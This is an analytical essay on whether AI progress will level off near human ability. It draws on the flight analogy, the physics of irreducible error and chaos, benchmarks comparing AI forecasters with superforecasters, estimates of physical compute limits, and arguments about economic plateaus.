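AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with ten machines. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, wanted to know how engineers do against evolution when both work on the same problem. It used two measures. One is how far a flyer travels on a given amount of energy. The other multiplies this by the flyer's total mass, to allow for the fact that heavy things take more energy to keep up. These are some of the average results:

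| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model airplane) | 0.12 | 32 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered) | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| Airbus Zephyr S (solar-powered) | 111.7 | 1,490 |

Measured by mass times distance per unit of energy, the albatross is 3.6 times as efficient as the 747, and the Zephyr is 50 times as efficient as the albatross. On the same energy, the butterfly flies more than 200 times as far as the Zephyr and more than 100 million times as far as the 747, mostly because a butterfly weighs half a gram and a 747 weighs hundreds of tonnes. The butterfly also flies 1,500 times as far as the albatross, though the albatross is ten times as efficient when mass is included.

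Airlines want to move passengers cheaply and quickly, which neither measure quite captures. The Gossamer Albatross, a pedal-powered aircraft that carried only its pilot, could fly about four times as far as a full 747 of the 1970s on the same energy per person. But it took almost three hours to cross the English Channel.

A little physics helps to check the first column. An aircraft of mass m has to overcome drag equal to its weight, mg, divided by its lift-to-drag ratio, L/D. If a share η of its energy becomes useful thrust, then flying a distance d takes energy

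E = mgd / (η × L/D)

and therefore

md/E = η × (L/D) / g

Mass cancels out on the right-hand side of the formula, which is why this measure is fairer to large aircraft. For a 747 with a lift-to-drag ratio of 17 and 35% efficient engines, the formula gives 0.61, which matches the table.

The Zephyr's figure of 111.7 can't be a real efficiency, because η times the lift-to-drag ratio would have to be about 1,100, and the best gliders have a lift-to-drag ratio of around 70. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) gets the figure by dividing the 56,000 kilometers of the plane's record flight by the energy in a single charge of its 24 kilograms of batteries. But the plane recharges from sunlight every day. Airbus' *High-altitude flight powered by the sun* describes sunlight as the only energy such aircraft use.

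AI Impacts also gives the length of the flight as 26 days, which was the previous record. The US Army report it quotes says the new flight lasted 1,500 hours, or about 62 days. If the Zephyr used a full charge every night, its score falls to about 1.8, a little below the albatross's. Counting the energy it used in daylight would lower the score further. On distance alone, the butterfly's lead over the Zephyr grows from about 200 to about 15,000.

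The albatross's figure has a similar flaw. An albatross has a lift-to-drag ratio of about 20, and its muscles turn at most a quarter of its food energy into work, so it could score only about 0.5 by flapping, slightly less than a 747. It scores higher because it also takes energy from the wind, which AI Impacts left out of the total, as it did with sunlight. Using energy from its surroundings is a skill that matters to a bird looking for food, but it is different from using fuel efficiently.

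Before adding the Zephyr in October 2022, AI Impacts had concluded that evolution and engineers were fairly evenly matched, though evolution did better when mass was included. Adding the Zephyr, a doubtful entry, changed the result to a fiftyfold advantage for engineers. The earlier conclusion is closer to the truth, but AI Impacts called the evidence weak because neither engineers nor natural selection had optimized only for its two measures.

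### Kokotajlo's argument from engines

Daniel Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) used flight to challenge a common argument that advanced AI is far away. According to that argument, the brain is complex, mysterious and efficient, we don't know how to build machines with those qualities, and evolution took a very long time to produce them. Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, replied that all of this would be true even if AI were easy to build.

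He set out the disagreement as a debate between two characters, first about AI and then, in almost the same words, about flying machines in the late 1800s. Shorty says that the key variables for flight are the power and weight of engines. Once engines deliver more power per kilogram than bird muscle, someone should be able to build a flying machine within a few years. Longs objects that birds differ from machines in many ways. Birds flap, sense and react to small eddies in the air, and soar for hours without moving their wings. Longs adds that nobody knows how birds avoid crashing, and that evolution needed billions of generations to produce these abilities.

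Before he had any data, Kokotajlo guessed that power per kilogram was the key variable. His assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, then collected figures for engines from before and after 1903, the year of the Wright brothers' first flight. Kokotajlo plotted them by date and drew a bar across the graph to show the power per kilogram of bird muscle. Engines improved steadily and reached the bar at about the time the Wrights flew. The data were incomplete. Many of the steam engine weights were for whole locomotives, and the bar came from a single species of bird, but he didn't think better data would change the picture much.

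The Wright Flyer shows why there would be a threshold. It weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot, and its engine produced about 9 kilowatts, or 26 watts per kilogram of aircraft. The engine weighed about 82 kilograms, so it delivered 110 watts per kilogram of its own weight and made up a quarter of the total. At half that power per kilogram, the engine would have had to make up half the total weight, and at a quarter, it would have left no weight for wings or a pilot. An engine with ten times the power per kilogram would have let the Wrights fly a machine with ten times the drag. This is what Kokotajlo means when he says that brute force makes a problem easier. Although more power doesn't make a bad design fly, it increases the number of designs that can.

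He also argues that evolution tends to produce small, complex brains rather than large, simple ones. Suppose an artificial neural network ten times the size of the brain, with a simple structure and ten times as much training, would be as capable as a person. Evolution would still not have built it, because a brain that size would need too much food and a childhood ten times as long would give a child many more chances to die. Instincts save learning time and also direct an animal towards survival and offspring. Evolution tests small refinements in millions of individuals anyway, so it can keep adding them.

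In terms of probability, a fact should change our minds only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other:

new odds that AI is easy = old odds × P(complex brain, if AI is easy) / P(complex brain, if AI is hard)

Suppose the brain is certain to be complex if AI is hard, and 95% likely to be complex if AI is easy. Someone who thought easy and hard AI were equally likely should then lower their probability that AI is easy from 50% to about 49%. So the brain's complexity is almost no evidence that AI is hard. This doesn't show that AI is easy, and Kokotajlo didn't claim it did.

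He also explained how to strengthen the argument he was criticizing. A skeptic should name a property of the brain, show that AI can't do without it, and show that engineers won't find it soon after their machines are large enough. His example was the ability to learn from little data. An AI that learns slowly might be useless for running a company, because the world would have changed by the time it had enough experience. He thought this version was much better but still wasn't convinced, because in 1895 someone could have made an equally plausible argument about keeping an aircraft steady.

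### Was engine power the key variable?

The difficulty of keeping an aircraft steady is the obvious alternative to weak engines as an explanation for why powered flight took so long. Samuel Langley's 1903 airplane had a 52-horsepower engine that delivered nearly four times as much power per kilogram as the Wrights'. It fell into the Potomac River on both attempts, the second one nine days before the Wrights flew. Kokotajlo thinks insight and experiment decided who would invent the airplane, while engines decided in which decade. Langley's failure is consistent with this, since good engines were available and the Wrights solved the remaining problems almost at once.

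Kokotajlo's own example of a crude design went wrong in a similar way. He imagined a craft with immensely powerful engines that would stay upright because its center of gravity was low. But a low center of gravity does not stabilize something that hangs from rotors, and he later admitted the mistake. Even with unlimited power, an aircraft's designer has to work out how to control it.

The power per kilogram needed for flight also falls as designs improve. Kokotajlo estimates that human muscles, at their best, deliver about a tenth as much power per kilogram as a bird's, yet in 1979 a cyclist pedaled the Gossamer Albatross across the English Channel. Its large, light wings and modern materials let it fly without an engine. If engineers had known in 1850 what they knew in 1979, power per kilogram would not have been the obstacle. A forecast based on one variable works only while designs improve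 more slowly than that variable does, or at a predictable rate.

### Fusion as a counterexample

Critics offered nuclear fusion as a counterexample. The sun proves that fusion can release energy, just as birds prove that flight is possible. A Shorty of the 1950s might have said that temperature and pressure were the key variables and that the details would take a few years to work out. Experimental reactors have since heated plasma to several times the temperature of the sun's center, but no commercial fusion power station exists yet.

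One reply is that the sun is a poor model for a power station. Its core produces only about 280 watts per cubic meter, less than a human body does, and it gives off so much energy only because it is enormous. A useful reactor has to produce far more power per cubic meter, so perhaps engineers have not reached the threshold yet. This may be right, but if we explain every failure by saying that the real threshold was higher, we can't test the method.

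A better question is what people could do with more of the key variable, such as engine power or computing power. More engine power let inventors fly worse designs, and they could build and test a glider in a few weeks. More computing power lets AI researchers train larger networks and also test more ideas, because the whole experiment runs on a computer. AI resembles flight in this respect more than it resembles fusion, where a large reactor costs billions of dollars and takes many years to build, so researchers can try few designs. Machines the size of a cell that copy themselves are also hard to develop. Cells prove that such machines are possible, but even with a tool that could put every atom in place, researchers would still have to work out how to design one.

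### Flight evolved four times

Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats all evolved flight separately, which suggests that flight isn't very hard to reach. Human-level intelligence has evolved only once. If it is much harder to reach than flight, comparing the two makes AI look easier to build than it is.

Many of the abilities that make up intelligence are more common. Ravens plan ahead, and crows can count. Critics replied that these abilities might come from a common ancestor and so have evolved only once. But Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports evidence that birds and mammals probably developed their complex neural circuits independently. That makes these abilities look easier to evolve, though crows have not combined them into anything like a civilization.

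The single known case is also weaker evidence than it seems. Any species that asks how easily intelligence evolves will find at least one example, itself, even if intelligence rarely evolves. And the first species to develop technology may spread across the planet before a second appears. Something that is hard to evolve may also be easy to engineer. No animal has wheels and an axle, but people have been making them for more than 5,000 years.

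### What has happened since 2021

Kokotajlo's counterpart to bird muscle was a network as large as the human brain, trained for the equivalent of a human lifetime. He left open exactly how much computing that would take. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ operations a second, which comes to 10²⁴ operations over thirty years (about 10⁹ seconds). Training GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³. Epoch AI puts models similar to GPT-4, released in 2023, at 1–4 × 10²⁵, so AI developers passed 10²⁴ in about 2022. Epoch AI also estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 500 times the lifetime figure.

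AI systems have since gone from writing a plausible page in 2020 to writing working software and proving new theorems. They improved through larger networks, more training and a series of refinements to the same basic method, roughly as Shorty would have predicted.

Brute force was also as important as Kokotajlo expected. On H100s at full speed, a run the size of Grok 4's would use about 100 million kilowatt-hours, while a brain uses about 5,000 in thirty years. Developers also used far more data than a child gets. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion words and parts of words, and a child hears perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Language models became useful without learning as efficiently as children do, so anyone who argued in 2021 that they would have to would have been wrong. In games, where data efficiency is easier to study, it also improved sooner than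 many people expected. Later in 2021, a program called EfficientZero matched typical human scores on a set of Atari games after the equivalent of two hours' play.

This is still a loose test of Kokotajlo's method. Carlsmith's range for the brain puts the milestone between 10²² and 10²⁶ operations, and growth of fivefold a year takes almost six years to cross that range. With a "few years" of further work added, the predicted window covers much of the 2020s. The networks also remained smaller than the brain. Falk and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, while the brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, which are roughly comparable to parameters. So either size matters less than Kokotajlo assumed or a parameter does more than a synapse.

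It is also unclear how much current systems still lack. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 its staff gave six models tasks from their own jobs. None met the standard the staff expect of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities. Whatever these models lack may be like flapping, which aircraft never needed, like control, which aircraft needed and soon had, or like whatever is still missing from fusion. We can't determine which from Kokotajlo's argument, because that depends on what the remaining tasks require.

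## Whether the tasks themselves cap intelligence near the human level

Some tasks have a best possible result that no brain or machine can beat. If most important tasks are like this, and people already come close to the best result, then AI could be free of all the brain's biological constraints and still be only slightly more capable than people.

### Irreducible error and chaos

Suppose a bent coin lands heads 70% of the time, and a forecaster states the probability of heads before each toss. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0, and lower is better. A forecaster who always says 70% scores 0.09 when the coin lands heads and 0.49 when it lands tails, which averages 0.21 over many tosses.

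If the true chance is p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

(f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term is the forecaster's own error, and it is zero when f equals p. This is why forecasters get the best Brier score by stating what they believe, as Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds explain in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*. The second term is the *irreducible error*, which remains for any predictor, however capable, given the information available. For this coin it is 0.21, so no forecaster can expect a better score. Someone who always says 50% can expect 0.25, and so can someone who always says 90%.

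A forecaster who has never seen the coin can learn about it by watching tosses. If the forecaster uses the share of heads so far as the probability of heads on the next toss, the expected score is 0.21 + 0.21/n after n tosses, which is 0.231 after ten tosses and 0.212 after a hundred. A superintelligence that had seen the same ten tosses could hardly do better than a person who counted the heads.

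Better information can lower the irreducible error, though. The statistician Persi Diaconis and his colleagues used a machine that tossed a coin so consistently that it always landed the same way up. Anyone who knew how the coin started could predict every toss.

Chaos limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, because small errors in measuring the present grow exponentially. If the error doubles every day, and a forecast becomes useless once the error has grown a thousandfold, the forecast is good for about ten days. Measuring the present a thousand times more precisely adds only ten days, and a million times more precisely adds twenty. A more intelligent forecaster with the same instruments would gain nothing, unless the old forecaster was making avoidable mistakes.

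### The case that people are already near the cap

In March 2026 the AI researcher François Chollet wrote in a series of posts that "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound". The ratio is how much ability to handle new situations a system gets from a given amount of experience. Chollet compared raising it to making a ball rounder rather than a tower taller. Once the ball is nearly round, any improvement is small. He thinks smart people are close to the optimum, though not quite at it. Machines will also have more speed, more working memory and perfect recall, but he says people can get most of this from tools.

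In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim. They expect AI to go far beyond people in relatively few real-world tasks, as it has in chess. In many others, they think the irreducible error is high and "human performance is essentially near that limit". For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, or at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the forecasters work in teams with simple automated tools.

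They admit that the prediction is imprecise. People have well-known minor weaknesses, such as stating probabilities that are consistently too high or too low, and it is unclear how large a lead AI could gain from these weaknesses without contradicting the prediction. They expect AI to keep improving, but not to become more capable than people who use it.

In an essay that Asia Times republished in 2026, the economist Noah Smith suggests that people specialize in a few mental tasks, such as finding patterns in sparse data and forming judgments from them, and may be close to the best possible performance at those tasks. The mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but he would sound like any other smart person when discussing where to have lunch. AI might likewise surpass Tao at mathematics but never be much better than a thoughtful person at choosing a restaurant.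 Smith's reason is that data contain limited information, and chaos can make it extremely hard to extract more.

Smith nevertheless expects AI to transform production, for three reasons that don't depend on its being much smarter than a person. First, companies can build more machines, whereas the number of people depends on the birth rate. Second, AI could learn the unwritten techniques that are spread across a firm's workers. Smith gives the example of Zeiss, a German company where nobody knows everything that goes into making its mirrors for chipmaking machines. The mirrors are so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter. Third, nature may follow some regularities that are too complicated for a person to grasp but that a computer could use. Smith calls these "cloud laws", and human language may be one example. If they are common, he argues, Chollet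 is wrong to think that groups of people with ordinary tools can match AI at science.

### Why a bound on efficiency leaves room for improvement

A limit on efficiency doesn't limit total output. The best gas power stations turn 64% of their fuel's energy into electricity, and thermodynamics prevents that figure from rising much further, but a country can still generate more electricity by building more stations. Similarly, two systems that learn equally well from each example can differ enormously in how many examples they see, how fast they work and how many copies are running.

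Narayanan and Kapoor reply that speed is irrelevant in most areas, because few jobs need fast reactions or long calculations. But speed also determines how much work a person can do before a deadline. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that a language model can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. People often rely on judgment because a full analysis would take too long, and a faster system can do that analysis in time.

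Memory is harder to replace with tools than Chollet suggests. In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Alex Towell points out that a notebook can store 500 variables but doesn't help anyone think about them all at once. People can hold only about seven items in mind at a time. Five hundred variables form 124,750 pairs and more than 20 million groups of three, and a pattern might involve any of them. Towell's example is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids. Thousands of these amino acids may affect one another, and scientists had computers and databases for decades without solving the problem. The claim that people with tools can match AI is true by definition if "tools" include AI systems like AlphaFold.

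Towell also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, that no method is best across all possible problems. This is a weaker argument, because the theorem gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including those with no pattern. It shows that the optimum depends on the kind of problem, but it doesn't show how far people are from the optimum on problems that matter.

Nobody has measured that distance. The usual theoretical optimum is Solomonoff induction, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No computer can carry it out in full, so we can't compare people with it. Towell accepts that people learn efficiently, partly because they did better than AI on ARC, Chollet's own test of abstract reasoning. But outperforming machines doesn't show that people are near an optimum, and machines have since caught up.

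Small improvements can be valuable even when performance is already nearly perfect. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, the chance is 90%. Such an improvement is possible only if the remaining errors are avoidable, which is likely in programming and less likely in predicting wars.

### Chess, mathematics and weather

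Chess involves no luck or hidden information, so its irreducible error is zero. Computers have beaten the human world champion since 1997, and their lead can be measured by the handicap they can give. At first, the best people could win again with a one-pawn handicap. The lead is now worth about 2.4 pawns, according to Scott Alexander's August 2026 essay *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The best human players before 1997 were therefore at least that far from perfect play, even though people had studied chess for centuries.

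Magnus Carlsen's peak chess rating was 2,882, and the best programs are rated around 3,600. If both ratings were on the same scale, which is only roughly true, Carlsen would be expected to score less than 2% against one of these programs. Chess probably does have a cap on skill not far above the best programs. When they play each other from the normal starting position, nearly every game is a draw, so organizers make them start from unbalanced positions.

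Mathematics also lacks the irreducible error that a coin toss has, because a proof is either valid or not. In 2026 an AI model disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old problem about which polynomial formulas have an inverse that is also polynomial. Smith writes that Tao used AI to help him understand the solution, and that the best models now solve Erdős problems, open questions that Paul Erdős posed during the twentieth century, almost with ease. Many of these questions had remained unsettled for decades because the answers were hard for people to find.

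Narayanan and Kapoor could count mathematics as another exception. The investor Clifford Sosin, quoted by Smith, groups it with programming and most administrative work as fields where good solutions are relatively easy to check. But the exceptions now include a large share of skilled office work, so the claim that there are "relatively few" is becoming hard to defend.

Weather is chaotic, so it tests the claim more directly. Traditional forecasts come from supercomputers that solve the equations of air flow, while AI models learn from decades of past weather. In June 2025 Google DeepMind reported that its model's five-day predictions of the positions of hurricanes and other tropical cyclones were on average 140 kilometers closer to the actual positions than those of the leading European system. Its five-day forecasts were about as accurate as the European system's three-and-a-half-day forecasts.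 A gain of that size had typically taken more than a decade.

Such gains should stop at some horizon. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that this horizon exists however precisely we measure the atmosphere, because errors in small features, such as thunderstorms, grow faster than errors in large ones. In a standard theory of turbulence, the time an error takes to spread from features of one size to features twice as large is proportional to the size raised to the power ⅔. Each time we halve the size of the smallest feature we can measure, we therefore gain 63% as much forecast time as from the halving before. If the first halving adds five days, the next adds 3.1 and the one after that 2.0. Infinitely many halvings would add only 13.5 days in total.

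Simulations by Fuqing Zhang and colleagues in 2019 suggested that everyday weather outside the tropics can be predicted at most about two weeks ahead. Useful forecasts at the time reached about ten days. The two-week limit is uncertain. In 2025 Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim used records of later weather to find the starting conditions that would have made an AI model's forecasts of past weather most accurate. Forecasts from those conditions stayed useful for more than 30 days, but nobody could have made them in advance. Small errors may also spread more slowly in the model than in the real atmosphere.

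### How ForecastBench compares people with AI

Geopolitical forecasting is the best available test of Narayanan and Kapoor's view, because they named it themselves and researchers have scored forecasts for decades. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' predictions about politics and economics and checking which came true. The experts did little better than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group he called superforecasters, who were consistently much better than others.

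Tetlock is now president of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench. Each round has 500 questions. Half are "market" questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites, where people bet on or estimate the chance of an event. The other half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. Epoch AI notes that the models can't have memorized the answers, since nobody knows them when the models make their forecasts.

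The institute converts the Brier score, after adjusting it for the difficulty of the questions, into an index:

(1 − √Brier score) × 100

A forecaster with perfect foresight scores 100, and one who always says 50% scores 50. The 70% coin's irreducible error of 0.21 corresponds to an index of 54. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) gives the standings for autumn 2026. The last column converts them back to Brier scores.

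| Forecaster | Index | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
| Best specialized AI | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| General public | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Ordinary language models | over 61 | about 0.15 |
| Always saying 50% | 50 | 0.25 |

The specialized systems are mostly ordinary language models inside a program that manages their research. One from the company Cassi breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news, collects forecasts from several models and has another model combine them. Progress was faster than the institute's central estimates. Early in 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds extended the trend in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* and expected AI to match superforecasters in November 2026. A later calculation with the new index moved the date to May 2027, and both estimates had wide margins of error.

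### The report of likely parity and the objections to it

The Forecasting Research Institute announced the result in July 2026 in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The difference between Cassi's system and the superforecasters could easily be due to chance. If the two were equally accurate, a difference at least this large in the same direction would occur 41% of the time (a p-value of 0.41). Systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were also statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, but the case for parity was weaker, with p-values of 0.14 to 0.16. A high p-value doesn't prove that two forecasters are equal, and the institute says only that parity is likely.

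Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters had made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems were answering different questions two years later. The institute acknowledges that its adjustment for difficulty becomes less reliable as this gap grows. The superforecasters had also worked largely alone, although research shows that teams do better, and had little chance to update their forecasts. Matching this baseline therefore doesn't show that AI systems can match the teams in Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

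Good Judgment's other main objection was that AI systems could see the market prices, so they could score well by repeating the crowd's forecasts. It pointed out that one model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, measured how much the prices matter. As of August 2026, repeating the price would have scored 70.9 on market questions, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters and 76.6 for Cassi's system. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found that 442 of 527 sets of forecasts did significantly worse than the price and none did significantly better. ForecastBench's own test models scored 68.1 when given the price and 51.5 without it, close to the score for always saying 50%.

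But the superforecasters saw the prices too, and some cited the prices when explaining their forecasts. The comparison is therefore fairer than Good Judgment suggests, though it mainly measures how much each side could add to the crowd's estimate rather than how well either would do alone.

Dominus also found that the scores aren't comparable over time. In April, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) correctly reported that superforecasters led the best AI on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' score had fallen by 4.7 points, although it was still based on their 2024 forecasts. The institute's scale had shifted because the market questions in the pool had become harder on average.

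The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid some of these problems. Ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the AI systems during the same season, and Metaculus hides their forecasts from the AI systems. It then combines the forecasts of the ten people into one and does the same for the ten best AI systems. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question, where zero is a tie and a negative number means that the people did better:

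| Season | AI team's score against people |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

Neither of the 2026 results is statistically different from a tie. Among individual forecasters, people took nine of the top ten places in the spring and six in the summer, including the top four. Together with ForecastBench, these results make a strong case that AI had roughly caught up with top forecasters on ordinary questions by late 2026.

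AI is probably still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how a change in police funding would affect crime. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that experts think this is the case. These are often the questions that matter most for a decision.

### A ceiling or a crossing point

AI should level off at about human performance if people are near the limit of what anyone can predict, and pass them if they are far from it. In either case AI should match people at some point, so a match alone is almost no evidence for one possibility over the other.

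In July, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* predicted that we would have a good idea of the answer within a year and a decisive answer within two. That may be optimistic if AI pulls ahead slowly. The spring tournament had 99 questions and a margin of error of about ±3.6 points. Detecting a one-point lead with the same noise would take about 1,300 questions. A 20-point lead, as large as people's lead over AI in mid-2025, would be obvious in a single season and would refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction by any reasonable standard.

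A long tie would support them, but it could have other explanations. AI might have stopped improving for reasons unrelated to the task, or the questions might be too easy to separate good forecasters from better ones. Half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves little room to improve. De Neufville says top forecasters already use AI for research, so the human forecasts in future contests may also partly reflect AI's abilities.

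If a forecaster's probabilities are already the best that the available information allows, averaging them with someone else's can only make them worse. Yet teams of superforecasters beat individuals. In the spring tournament, the best single AI system scored −4.5 against the human team, while combinations of two to ten systems scored around −2. That difference is small compared with the noise, but both results suggest that individual forecasters, human or AI, have not reached the limit of what the available information allows, though teams might have.

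Forecasts about AI leave even more room for improvement. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, that year. Alexander gives this as an example of forecasters underestimating AI's progress, which he says they have done every year. A single forecast that was too low would prove little, but forecasters could reduce errors that always go in the same direction by correcting for them.

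The computer scientist Daniel Reeves thinks AI will level off near the ability of the best people. In 2010 he and his colleagues found that prediction markets were only 3–6% more accurate than simple statistical models at forecasting football results and films' earnings. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately make games hard to predict by keeping teams evenly matched. In football, the markets' Brier score was only about 0.04 better than that of always forecasting 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions are about world events, professional forecasters' scores were about 0.13 better than that baseline.

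Alexander puts the chance that AI will go far beyond top forecasters at about 70%. To estimate how far, he uses a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional forecasters about 35, the best human team 40–50 and perfect foresight 100. He then supposes that AI's final lead over people will resemble some past advance:

| If AI's final lead resembles | Highest score | Forecast for an event that will happen, when the market says 50% |
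|---|---|---|
| markets' lead over simple statistical models | 56 | 54% |
| the best team's lead over ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| computers' lead over people at chess | 85 | 62% |

These numbers are guesses, as Alexander says, and chess may be a poor guide to a field that involves so much chance. But they illustrate how AI could be clearly better than every human forecaster and still be unsure about most of what will happen. A gain of a few percentage points would be worth a lot to an investor who could use it thousands of times, and much less to someone making one decision.

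### How far software and chips could improve

Another way to look for a ceiling is to estimate how much more computing AI could use and how much more efficiently it could use it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) made rough estimates of both for the research organization Forethought in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* They measure progress in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of "effective compute", where getting the same result with a tenth of the computing counts as a tenfold increase.

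| Source of improvement | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Software | about 13 |
| Chip technology, present type | about 2 |
| Chip technology, near Landauer's limit | about 6 in total |
| Chip production, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 |
| Chip production, using all the sun's energy | about 9 more |

The software estimate assumes that the brain performs 10²⁴ operations over the years in which a person learns, and that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would need 10²⁹. If each operation was equally useful, software would have to improve by five orders of magnitude to learn as efficiently as a person. The estimate adds another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude because learning could be more efficient than a person's. People spend little of their lives in focused study, their learning materials could be much better, and the brain evolved within biological constraints. That gives a total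 of 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with 13 in the middle.

The total depends heavily on these assumptions. If we started from Grok 4's training run, which used 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the first step would be 2.7 orders of magnitude instead of five, and the middle estimate would fall to about 11. The additional 4 to 12 orders of magnitude are mostly a matter of judgment.

For chips, Ho and colleagues estimate that the present type could become about 200 times as efficient, which accounts for the first two orders of magnitude. The higher figure comes from Landauer's limit, which allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule at room temperature. Davidson and colleagues assume ten erasures for each operation on 8-bit numbers, which gives 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, 6.5 orders of magnitude more than today's figure of about 10¹³.

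Ten erasures per operation is optimistic. By Ho and colleagues' rule, multiplying two 8-bit numbers takes about 120 transistor switches, and a switch reliable enough for a large chip needs roughly 90 times Landauer's minimum energy. These figures reduce the possible improvement to about 3.4 orders of magnitude. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle do better than either estimate.

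Davidson and colleagues start their production estimate from the share of the world's electricity that AI chips used at the time, which they put at 0.1–0.3%. They suppose this share could grow a hundredfold, and that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the world economy now captures. Multiplying the two gives a factor of 300,000. Collecting all the sun's output in space would multiply the energy by another billion.

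Davidson and colleagues estimate that better software and chip technology could together increase effective compute by about 19 orders of magnitude, and that expanding production on Earth could raise the total to 24. They warn that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before these limits. Their estimates are also about the resources that go into AI, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about the results. With 10¹⁹ times as much effective compute, an AI might find proofs that no person could, but its expected score for predicting the bent coin would still be 0.21.

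## Whether AI will stop improving when it stops paying

Even if AI is far from its physical limits, somebody has to pay for each improvement. Airliners stopped getting faster because too few passengers would pay for more speed, and at least two writers have suggested that computing or AI will level off for the same reason.

### Cegłowski's forecast

In his September 2014 Idle Words talk, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski attributed the airliner plateau to diminishing returns, side effects such as sonic booms, and jets that were already good enough. He thought computing was going the same way. Each generation of chips needed a more expensive factory, and putting everything online harmed society in some ways. People were happily switching from desktop computers to phones, which were slower but good enough for taking pictures, making calls and browsing the web. He predicted that the internet of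 2060 would look recognizably the same as that of 2014.

Cegłowski's argument has partly held up. He said Intel could probably build a 20 GHz processor but wouldn't, and twelve years later nobody sells one. He also said the industry was turning away from very high performance because most people didn't need it. Phones and web browsers did stop needing much faster chips, but AI developers wanted all the computing power they could get, and selling chips for training neural networks made NVIDIA one of the most valuable companies in the world.

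He was more wrong about AI itself. He said the best anyone could do in simulating intelligence was a worm with 302 neurons, and that AI was progressing slowly and linearly. Eight days before the talk, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had posted a paper on "attention", a way for a neural network to pick out the relevant parts of a text. Attention became the core of modern language models. Simulated brains were a poor guide to AI's progress, much as flapping machines were to that of aircraft.

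### Raffel's question about language models

In *When will language models be good enough?* (2026), the machine-learning researcher Colin Raffel takes up Cegłowski's comparison more cautiously. He accepts that language models could keep improving but asks when the improvement will stop being worth the cost. He says the cost of training leading models grows about fivefold a year and cites leaked documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion. Current models are already helpful for many things, and some uses, such as getting a taco recipe, don't require a model that can solve research problems in mathematics.

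Raffel also retells a story from the programmer Simon Willison, who asked Anthropic's model Fable to fix a small fault in a user interface. Fable built its own system for running the program and taking screenshots, then changed two lines of code. Raffel thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better. He suspects that models good enough for most purposes could be much smaller than today's best, and suggests that developers work on shrinking them.

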